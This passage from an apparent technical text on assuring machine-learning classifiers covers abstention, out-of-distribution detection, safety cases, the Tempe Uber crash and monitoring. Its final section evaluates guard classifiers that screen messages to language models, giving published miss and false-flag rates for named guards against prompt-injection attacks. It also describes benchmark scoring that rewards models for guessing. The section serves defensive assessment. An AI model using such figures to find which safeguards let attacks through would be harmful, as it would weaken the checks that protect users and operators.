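A team can use the conformal method to control how many familiar pictures a detector rejects. If the team sets the threshold at the 950th smallest of 999 unfamiliarity scores from familiar pictures, the detector will reject about 5% of new familiar ones. The team can't get a similar guarantee for unfamiliar pictures without assuming something about what they look like. Any useful detector has to accept pictures that differ somewhat from the training examples, or it would reject almost everything. If the strange objects at a new site resemble the pictures the detector accepts, it will miss all of them, and the team can't rule this out from familiar pictures alone.

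In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a method that sees only familiar examples can approach the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that it can't in several general settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

It is hard to decide when to reject an input if familiar and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose a dark shape on the track is sometimes a shadow, which is familiar, and sometimes an unknown object that looks exactly the same. Whether the detector should reject the picture depends on how often each occurs. The training data show only how often shadows occur, so even unlimited training data would not determine the right decision.

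Fang and colleagues also found narrower conditions under which detection can be learned, so their results don't show that detectors are useless. But they put the burden of proof on a supplier who claims that a detector will catch "anything unusual". The supplier should state which kinds of unfamiliar input the claim covers and test each kind separately. At the crossing, these kinds might include fallen equipment, animals, a damaged lens and a camera knocked out of position.

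### What takes over

In Zoppi and colleagues' terms, abstention turns a wrong output into a missing one. That is an improvement only if the rest of the system can handle a missing output. Their examples show how much this varies:

| System | Possible response to an abstention | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Check map data, alert the driver or brake | The correct answer must come early enough for braking or steering to work |
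| Train | Enter a safe state after several missing outputs in a row | Stopping has to be safe at that place |
| Aircraft | Continue with another method | The aircraft can't simply stop |

A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in two seconds. If a child steps out 25 metres ahead, a driver who needs two seconds to take over will be too late. The car must brake before anyone has confirmed what is ahead, but needless braking can cause a collision with the vehicle behind. Waiting for the next image is reasonable if a single image was blurred, but in fog the classifier may abstain on every image until the car is too close to stop.

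A human reviewer has more time at the crossing, but may also find the rejected pictures hard. With the threshold at 0.95, the classifier hands over 150 pictures, 20 of which it would have got wrong. If the reviewer gets 10% of them wrong, the system makes 19 errors in total, 4 by the classifier and 15 by the reviewer, which is a modest improvement on the 24 it would make without abstaining. If the reviewer gets 15% wrong, the total is about 26, so abstaining makes the system worse. The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on the rejected pictures, because a low error rate on ordinary pictures is very weak evidence of a low one on the rejected ones.

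The reviewer's mistakes also belong in Chow's rule. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, a handover costs 5 + 100h, and the classifier should abstain only when

p > 0.05 + h

With h = 0.10, the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Handing the grey smear in the fog over to a person only adds a delay, because a person looking at the same picture faces the same Bayes error. The railway instead needs radar or a rule to stop the train.

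### How reviewers respond to a classifier

Reviewers can also lose their independence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram from what they were told was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, the researchers made 12 wrong.

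| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small, and it compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than readings with and without help, but it still gives a strong reason not to treat a human check as independent of the classifier. Suppose a fault tree multiplies a classifier error rate of 2% by a reviewer error rate of 20%, giving a 0.4% chance that both are wrong. If the reviewer is wrong 80% of the time when the classifier is wrong, that chance is 1.6%.

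As a precaution, reviewers can give their own answer before seeing the classifier's. This takes longer and loses some of the benefit when the classifier is right, but its answers on rejected inputs are unreliable anyway. Workload also matters. If 15% of the crossing camera's 10,000 daily pictures went to reviewers and each took 30 seconds, reviewing them would take 12.5 hours a day. The railway can measure how much tired reviewers miss by adding pictures with known obstructions to the queue.

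### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that could abstain may not do so if its developers never reward it for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests of these models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best answer has probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Guessing scores better whenever p is above zero, so developers who select and adjust models to do well on such tests encourage them to guess. The paper examined ten widely used evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

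They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points. This is Chow's rule with the costs used above. If a mistake costs 100 and a handover 5, a correct answer is 5 better than a handover and a wrong one is 95 worse, a ratio of 1 to 19.

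OpenAI's summary of the paper illustrates the effect with two of its models from 2025 on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with 1 point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate but gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model, a difference that can be missed in an accuracy table. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that scoring caused the difference.

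The same problem arises when a railway chooses between image classifiers. If the railway counts every abstention as a failure, the crossing's classifier scores 97.6% when it answers everything and 84.6% when it abstains below 0.95 confidence. Yet with the costs above and a reliable reviewer, the version that abstains costs less than half as much to run.

Changing the score gives developers a reason to train models that abstain, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which answers are likely to be wrong. A model that reports 96% confidence but is right 70% of the time would still answer under a threshold of 95%, and would lose 5 points per question on average. Kalai and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on the model having a usable estimate of its own error.

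## Arguing that the classifier is safe and checking it in use

A classifier with good test results, calibrated scores and a rule for abstaining can still be unsafe to install. Engineers also have to show that the test resembled the real crossing, that the limit on errors was strict enough, and that whatever takes over when the classifier abstains works. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

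### From the top claim to a bound on failure

A safety case consists of claims, assumptions and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the classifier misses fewer than 1 obstruction in 1,000". Zhao and colleagues present theirs in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that splits each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. Their argument has six steps:

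1. The top claim is that the network is sufficiently safe.
2. To support it, the developers claim that the network has every property that matters for safety. Zhao and colleagues work out only reliability in detail, and discuss others, such as fairness and interpretability, more briefly.
3. The reliability claim is that the probability of failure on demand is below a required value. This value comes from the design of the whole system, a regulator or a comparison with human performance.
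4. Conservative Bayesian inference supports the reliability claim by combining a prior belief about the failure rate with a record of operation.
5. The inference needs two claims of its own: that the prior is justified, and that demands are i.i.d. while the network and its operational profile stay the same.
6. Evidence from development supports the prior, and monitoring checks that the conditions assumed during development still hold.

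Zhao and colleagues illustrate the prior with inputs on a line. A verification tool proves that the network's predicted class stays the same within a fixed distance of certain points. If the network classifies those points correctly, and all inputs within that distance of a point have the same true class as that point, the error rate is at most the share of the operational profile outside the proven intervals. If the intervals contain 99.99% of the profile, the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

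The tool could have a bug, or the true class could change within an interval, so an assessor might assign a probability of only 0.9 that this bound holds. As calculated earlier, 830 tests without an error would then give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The logic is sound, but it would be very hard to apply to a camera, because the proven regions around any realistic set of labelled pictures would not cover 99.99% of the profile. Zhao and colleagues also say that setting the 0.9 rigorously is an open challenge.

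### Doubt about the answer, the error rate and the argument

An assessor can be unsure about one of the classifier's answers, the estimated error rate, or the argument that connects the estimate to safety, and each kind of doubt needs a different remedy.

| Doubt about | Example at the crossing | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer** | The classifier gives "clear" a score of 0.6 on a foggy picture | A second sensor or a better picture |
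| **The error rate** | It missed 5 of 50 obstructions, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 20% | More independent tests |
| **The argument** | All 50 obstructions may have been lorries in daylight | Comparing the test with records from real crossings |

Doubt about the argument can outweigh the other two. Suppose conservative Bayesian inference gives 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, provided that its assumptions hold, and the assessor is 90% sure that they do. The guaranteed confidence is then 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Nothing limits the failure probability in the other 14.5% of cases, so in the worst case its average is

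0.855 × 0.001 + 0.145 × 1 ≈ 14.6%

Few systems fail every time their assumptions are wrong, so this is an upper bound rather than a forecast. Even if further testing raised the 95% to 100%, the bound would stay above 10%, so checking the assumptions would do more to lower it.

### Where such arguments are weak

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for weaknesses in the context that a safety argument takes for granted, in its evidence, and in the inference from evidence to claim. They apply this to a network that detects pedestrians. Its developers might argue, for example, that a detector for out-of-distribution inputs will make the network safer.

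- **Context:** the developers can't say which inputs are unfamiliar unless they can describe the familiar ones, and nobody has a complete description of what a pedestrian can look like.
- **Evidence:** unfamiliar inputs are rare, so the developers have to test the detector largely on artificial examples.
- **Inference:** even an excellent detector may hardly lower the failure rate if most failures occur on familiar inputs.

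Burton and Herd also distinguish the estimated failure rate from the actual one. Their formula for the estimate counts every sampled input equally, while the actual rate depends on an operational profile that nobody knows completely. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't show that the team sampled the right conditions. The team needs a qualitative argument for that, such as an explanation of why its list of weather conditions is complete.

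Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate a single confidence figure for an argument. Burton and Herd object that these methods depend on subjective judgements about the argument's parts. The same objection applies to the assessor's 90% figure above, so that calculation is more useful for comparing remedies than for reporting a level of safety.

One remedy they suggest is to simplify the requirement. A system that must detect every obstacle, human or not, doesn't need a complete definition of a pedestrian. They don't test this on a real detector, but a fatal crash in 2018 shows why it could matter.

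### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline based on the car's own data:

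| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
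| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the class changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman had been crossing the road throughout.

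A correct label might not have been enough either, because the system could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from the person's movement, and only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

The one-second suppression was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

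Removing the suppression alone would probably not have saved her. The system's limits allowed braking to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only to 30–35 mph. The more serious problem was the delay during the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the system had detected an object but not recognised the danger.

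Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines a safety-related failure as a model error that later processing does not adequately correct, so that it can lead to an unsafe action. By this definition, the classifier's errors led to a safety-related failure partly because of the system's design. Uber's system treated each new class as certain and each reclassified object as new, even though a class that changes several times in a few seconds is a clear sign of uncertainty. The system could have kept the object's earlier positions whatever its class, or slowed the car until the class was stable. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the positions.

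Uber had also removed other layers of protection. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be optimistic.

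The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators, and the system gave no alert when it began to suppress braking.

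A safety case would have had to state the assumptions that pedestrians would use crosswalks and that the operator would be watching. Uber's own training contradicted the first by preparing operators for jaywalkers. The second was at odds with long-established research on automation, which showed that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails.

Uber's experience on the route could not fill these gaps. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved hitting a pedestrian. Even if every trip had tested the same unchanged system without a pedestrian collision, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of hitting a pedestrian was below about 1 in 17,000 per trip.

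### When two classifiers miss the same object

Redundancy means having a second component that can prevent harm when the first one fails. If two classifiers each miss 1% of obstructions and the train stops when either raises an alarm, the system fails only when both miss the same obstruction. This happens once in 10,000 obstructions only if their errors are independent.

Errors can coincide even if separate teams build the classifiers. Let θ(x) be the chance that a classifier built for this task misses obstruction x. If two teams work separately but face the same difficulties, then

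P(both miss) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The variance is zero only if every obstruction is equally hard. Suppose 1% of obstructions are in thick fog, and each classifier misses half of those and about 0.5% of the rest. Both still have an overall miss rate of 1%, but they miss the same obstruction about once in 400.

| Share of one classifier's misses that the other also misses | Both miss |
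|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 400 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Zhao and colleagues regard this dependence as an open problem in setting reliability targets for separate components, because a difficult demand is likely to make both components fail. The earlier results on ensembles suggest that the overlap in failures depends on how much the networks share, but they don't show how often two networks miss the same dangerous object.

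A supplier therefore has to test both classifiers on the same obstructions and measure the overlap, which is the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses. At a miss rate of 1%, it takes about 10,000 obstructions to collect 100 misses by the first classifier. If the second also misses 25 of those, the 95% upper bound on the overlap is about 33%, which puts the upper bound on the joint miss rate at roughly 1 in 300. The supplier should also calculate the overlap separately for fog, snow and night, where a shared weakness is most likely.

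A second classifier also adds false alarms. If each has a false positive rate of 2%, stopping the train when either one raises an alarm gives a combined rate between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Requiring both to agree before the train stops would reduce false alarms, but could raise the miss rate from 1% to as much as 2%.

Using different sensors removes some shared causes of failure, since fog affects a camera more than a radar. But extra sensors can't compensate for a fault in a component they share. Uber's car had radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and eleven cameras, all of which fed a single system for tracking objects.

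Zhao and colleagues also mention a design in which a simpler classifier, small enough for engineers to verify, takes over when the main one has low confidence. This doesn't help when the main classifier is confidently wrong. It would be safer to run both on every picture and use the simpler one's answer whenever they disagree.

### Monitoring with labelled samples

Any of the safety case's assumptions can stop being true, so Dong and colleagues recommend re-estimating the main figures in the reliability argument while the system is in use. The most direct method is to label a random sample of new inputs. If the railway labels 100 of the crossing's 10,000 daily pictures, it will have about 3,000 labelled pictures a month. At an error rate of 2%, it should find about 60 errors among them.

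The alarm threshold has to allow for chance variation in the monthly error count. With a threshold of 80 errors a month, a classifier whose error rate is still 2% would trigger a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months. If the rate doubled to 4%, the expected count would be 120, and the alarm would almost certainly go off.

The railway could detect a rise in the error rate sooner by keeping a running score instead of waiting until the end of the month. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, it would add ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.69 to the score for each error and ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.021 for each correct answer, resetting the score to zero whenever it fell below zero. An alarm at a score of 6 would typically detect the doubled error rate after about a week of labelling, with a false alarm roughly once every two years.

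Random samples are much less useful for monitoring missed obstructions. If one picture in 1,000 shows an obstruction, a month's sample contains about three. If a classifier that used to miss 10% of obstructions began to miss half, the railway would still expect to see only one or two misses a month. Checking every alarm doesn't help, because a missed obstruction raises no alarm. The railway needs other sources of evidence, such as drivers' reports, pictures on which camera and radar disagree, or test objects that staff place on the track while it is closed.

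Labels can also arrive late. In medicine, the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks. If labels at the crossing took 30 days, the classifier would process 300,000 pictures, about 300 of them showing obstructions, before the first label arrived. A rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30% would cause about 60 extra misses in that time.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Statistical comparisons of inputs need no labels, so they can give an earlier warning. *SafeML* (2020) describes a monitor that works in four steps:

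1. After training, store the distribution of the input features for each class.
2. In use, collect a batch of new inputs and estimate the same distributions.
3. Calculate the distance between the old and new distributions.
4. If the distance is small, continue. If it is large, switch to another method or alert a person.

One such distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 10% of the old pictures and 40% of the new ones are darker than a certain level, the distance for brightness is at least 0.30.

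*SafeML* also uses these distances to estimate accuracy, but the estimates from five of its six distance measures were furthest off for the least accurate classifier, where a warning was most needed. This was a straight-line classifier tested on an artificial dataset whose two classes can't be separated by a straight line. Its lowest measured accuracy was 51%, but the five measures put its accuracy between 76% and 99%. For four better classifiers, all with a lowest accuracy of at least 97%, the same measures were within 9 percentage points.

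A distance between inputs also can't detect concept shift if the pictures stay the same. Measures that compare one feature at a time miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all pictures are dark and half show snow, and at first the two are independent, so a quarter are both dark and snowy. If snow later falls only at night, that share doubles to a half, but half of all pictures are still dark and half still show snow.

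Large batches cause the opposite problem, because the test detects changes that may be too small to affect errors. When the stored sample is very large, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.043 is statistically significant at the 5% level for 1,000 independent new pictures, and 0.0043 is enough for 100,000. Daily checks at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year for each feature if nothing had changed. A distance alarm is therefore a good reason to label more pictures, but by itself it is weak evidence that the classifier has become safe or unsafe.

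### When to withdraw the classifier

Burton and Herd propose that operators restrict a system or remove it from service when new evidence contradicts the safety case, until the developers can make a new argument with enough confidence. The railway should decide in advance what counts as such evidence, because after an incident it will be under pressure to explain the result away. For a classifier that supposedly misses fewer than 1 obstruction in 1,000, the rules might be:

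| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two misses among the first 100 obstructions | Withdraw the classifier, since a true claim would produce this result less than once in 200 times |
| Labelled errors pass the alarm threshold only in fog | Stop relying on the classifier in fog |
| Staff replace the camera with a different model | Restrict use until the team has tested the new camera |
| Inputs have changed, but labelled errors have not | Label more pictures from the new conditions |
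| Labels stop arriving | Restrict use after a fixed number of days |

The railway also needs a plan for running the crossing after it withdraws the classifier, such as lowering the speed limit for trains. Without one, managers may keep a failing classifier in service because closing the line seems worse.

### Why an updated model needs new evidence

An update changes the function that the team tested. Suppose the old classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 pictures and the new one makes 15. The update may have corrected 12 errors and introduced 7 new ones. If the corrected errors were all false alarms and the new ones are all missed obstructions, the new classifier is more dangerous despite its lower error rate. Burton and Herd therefore require developers to show that improving one property has not unacceptably worsened another.

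Retraining also invalidates the temperature, the abstention threshold and the detector for unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on the old network's scores or features. The team has to recalibrate and retest them, and measure again how often the new network and any second classifier miss the same objects.

Test results from the old network can still reduce the amount of testing the new one needs. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence that the old network's error rate was at most 1 in 10,000, and is 90% sure that the new network is at least as good. The assessor's prior confidence that the new network meets the same limit is then at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Under conservative Bayesian inference, about 1,300 tests without an error would give 95% confidence that the new network's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 under the Clopper–Pearson bound. The assessor would also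 need to justify the 90%, for example with a record of earlier updates that all passed independent tests.

New evidence also has to cover the conditions in which the updated system will work. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped suppressing emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms, according to the NTSB. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Those results would not show how often the system brakes needlessly at 45 mph, the speed limit on the road in Tempe.

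## A full assessment of a classifier that screens messages to a language model

Companies that offer a language model to the public often use a classifier, usually called a guard or guardrail, to label each message "safe" or "unsafe" before the model answers. The system can then refuse an unsafe message, send it to a reviewer or run a slower check. Many guards can also check the model's answer before the user sees it.

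Some guards are small classifiers trained only for this task, such as Meta's Prompt Guard. Others are language models trained further to give a short verdict, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Nvidia's NemoGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A company can also instruct a general-purpose language model to answer "block" or "allow", without training it further.

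### Limits on misses and false flags

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier misses 5% of the harmful messages and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct, because harmful messages are as rare here as guns were for the camera system. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each flag, the work would take more than 42 hours a day. If the system refused every flagged message, it would refuse about 5,000 harmless requests a day.

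A slower second classifier could recheck the flagged messages. If it cleared 95% of the false flags and wrongly cleared 5% of the correct ones, about 250 false flags and 90 correct ones would remain. About a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct, but the number of missed messages would double to about ten a day. The team would have to measure both rates on flagged messages, as it would for a human reviewer.

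Whether five misses a day are tolerable depends on what the messages ask for and what happens next. The language model may refuse some of them. If it refused nine in ten, the service would give one harmful answer every two days on average. The team would have to measure this refusal rate on messages that the guard missed, since the guard and the model may fail on the same messages.

The false flag rate is easy to test. A random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about two harmful ones, and 100 false flags among the rest would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. The miss rate is much harder to measure, because finding 1,000 harmful messages by random sampling would mean labelling about 10 million. If the team instead sought out 1,000 harmful messages and the guard missed 50, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its miss rate would be 6.3%, but only if those messages resemble the harmful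 ones the service receives.

### Published error rates

Outside researchers have published miss and false flag rates for several guards against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues used two test sets in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (2026). The BIPIA test had 294 attacks hidden in outside material that the model reads, and 303 harmless texts. The Deepset test had 55 attacks in the user's own message, and 77 harmless messages.

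| Guard | BIPIA: missed | BIPIA: falsely flagged | Deepset: missed | Deepset: falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 15% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 13% | 22% | 7% | 86% |
| ProtectAI detector | 88% | 12% | 55% | 1% |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | 94% | 2% | 72% | 2% |

Meta's guard falsely flagged 22% of the harmless texts in one set and 86% in the other, so neither rate can be assumed to hold for a third kind of traffic. The Deepset test is also too small to show that a guard meets the limits in the example. Even if a guard missed none of the 55 attacks and flagged none of the 77 harmless messages, the upper bounds would be 5.3% for its miss rate and 3.8% for its false-flag rate. Two of the Deepset figures, 8% and 72%, can't be shares of 55 attacks because no whole number of attacks gives either percentage, so an assessor should ask for the counts.

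Most comparisons of guards report an F1 score instead of the two error rates. It combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 · correct flags / (2 · correct flags + misses + false flags)

F1 depends on how common harmful messages are in the test set. The guard in the example would score 97 out of 100 on a test set where half the messages were harmful, but less than 4 on the service's own traffic.

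In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows a selection. ToxicChat contains messages from real conversations with a chatbot, and PHTest contains harmless messages that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The last column gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, over seven test sets.

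| Guard | F1, ToxicChat | F1, OpenAI Moderation | Falsely flagged, PHTest | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 30 | 51 | 2% | 16.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51 | 74 | 7% | 12.7% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 73 | 73 | 27% | 11.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 77 | 78 | 20% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 69 | 68 | 20% | 13.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 71 | 73 | 23% | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 78 | 75 | 12% | 8.8% |

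The two guards with the fewest false flags on PHTest have the lowest F1 scores on ToxicChat. PHTest is deliberately difficult, so a false flag rate of 20% there doesn't mean a guard would flag 20% of ordinary messages. Researchers who didn't build LLaDA-Guard still need to confirm its lead.

### Whether a guard's confidence can be trusted

A guard that is a language model usually gets its confidence score from its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", rescaled to add up to 1. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used these scores to measure the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' messages (WildGuard) and 11.4% for models' answers (MD-Judge). WildGuard's ECE on messages ranged from 4.4% on one test set to 33.8% on another. Several guards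 gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, which was more than their accuracy justified.

Recalibration helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered WildGuard's average ECE on messages from 14.4% to 14.0% and left Llama Guard 3's at 16.1%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It divides the guard's probabilities by those the guard gives to an empty message, to remove any built-in preference for one verdict. This method gave the lowest average ECE for four of the six guards that screen messages, but the largest improvement was 2.9 percentage points, and it raised WildGuard's average ECE to 24.1%.

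Changing a classifier's training can do more to improve its calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to give consistent verdicts on texts with the same meaning reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by 35–40% on a set of chatbot answers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% afterwards.

Lek and colleagues' results show why ECE is not enough on its own. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, but their log losses are 1.69 and 0.50. A classifier that always gave "unsafe" a probability of 50% would score 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than no information. An operator who accepts high-confidence verdicts without review would not catch the confident mistakes that raise the log loss.

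LLaDA-Guard instead calculates its confidence by estimating how likely a message's words would be if the message were harmful and if it were harmless, then comparing the two. To turn this comparison into a probability, it assumes that harmful and harmless messages are equally common. If only 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a message rated 99% likely to be harmful really has about a 1% chance, even if the comparison is accurate.

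Published calibration figures also differ for the same guard on the same test set. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of measurements.

| ECE on OpenAI Moderation | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 33.8% | 20.6% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9% | 7.1% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | – | 28.8% | 4.5% |

For Qwen3Guard, the F1 scores differ too (66 and 79), so the two teams probably converted its verdicts into "safe" and "unsafe" in different ways. This is another reason for a buyer to run its own test.

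Calibration can get much worse when the format of the input changes. Pham and colleagues tested guards on three test sets, which covered records of AI agents using software tools and cases that the guard had to judge by a written policy. Every public guard whose calibration they measured had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these sets. On the agent records, the ECE of Qwen3Guard 0.6B was 49% and its F1 score fell to 10. A company that starts with a chatbot and later lets it use tools therefore needs a new assessment, even if the guard hasn't changed.

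Pham and colleagues retrained this guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. On the agent records, its F1 score rose to 66 and its ECE fell to 8%. The training also made abstention more practical, because the guard was confident enough to answer on 73% of the agent records with the calibration penalty, compared with 34% without it. However, the answers it gave without the penalty were more accurate. The training data were synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the guard is robust to entirely new tools or kinds of harm.

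Running a guard several times and checking whether its verdicts agree is a weak substitute for a calibrated score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) studies a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Generating new reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. The guard's F1 score on text is about 79, so it almost certainly makes many mistakes that repeated runs would reproduce.

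### A guardrail prompt with a certified miss rate

Some commercial language models don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers. A company that uses one as a guard can't set a threshold on its confidence, but can change its instructions, called the system prompt. Jawad and colleagues developed a way to choose a system prompt with an upper bound on missed attacks:

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.
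2. Use the first part to generate 20 candidate prompts, then freeze the list.
3. Run every candidate on the attacks in the certification part, and calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound on its miss rate. To be 90% confident in all 20 bounds together, allow each one a 0.5% chance of being wrong.
4. Keep the candidates whose bound is no higher than the target, and choose the one that passes the most harmless examples. If no candidate qualifies, return none.

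The method guarantees that, with at least 90% probability over the draw of certification data, any prompt it returns has a true miss rate no higher than the target. This guarantee assumes that the certification attacks are i.i.d. draws from the same distribution as future attacks, and that the language model stays the same. It sets no fixed limit on false flags. The theory shows only that the chosen prompt's performance on harmless examples is probably close to that of the best certified candidate.

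Small datasets make certification difficult. BIPIA had 903 attacks for certification, so a candidate could miss about 67 of them (7.4%) and still meet a target of 10%. Deepset had 149, which allowed only 5 misses (3.4%). The method found no certifiable prompt in 4 of the 12 combinations of two language models, two datasets and three targets.

A second version of the method keeps rewriting prompts in response to their results. This would normally invalidate the bound, as repeated use of any test set would. Jawad and colleagues therefore limit the information that the search receives from the certification data. The search first calculates a bound from the training data. If the certification data support that bound, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise it receives a rounded estimate, and it must stop when it reaches its limit on these estimates. This version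 found a certified prompt in all 12 combinations. The table shows its test results with GPT-5.4 mini as the guard.

| Highest permitted miss rate | BIPIA: missed | BIPIA: falsely blocked | Deepset: missed | Deepset: falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

Every miss rate was below its limit. With GPT-4o mini as the guard, Jawad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 random divisions of BIPIA with a limit of 20%. The procedure certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 met the limit on the test data. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. But none of the usable limits is as strict as the 5% in the example, and blocking even 11% of harmless messages would mean about 110,000 refusals a day.

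### When people choose their inputs

The certificate depends on future attacks coming from the same distribution as past ones. For a guard, this assumption is much less plausible than for a camera at a level crossing. Write Q(x) for the probability that a harmful message is x. The miss rate is then

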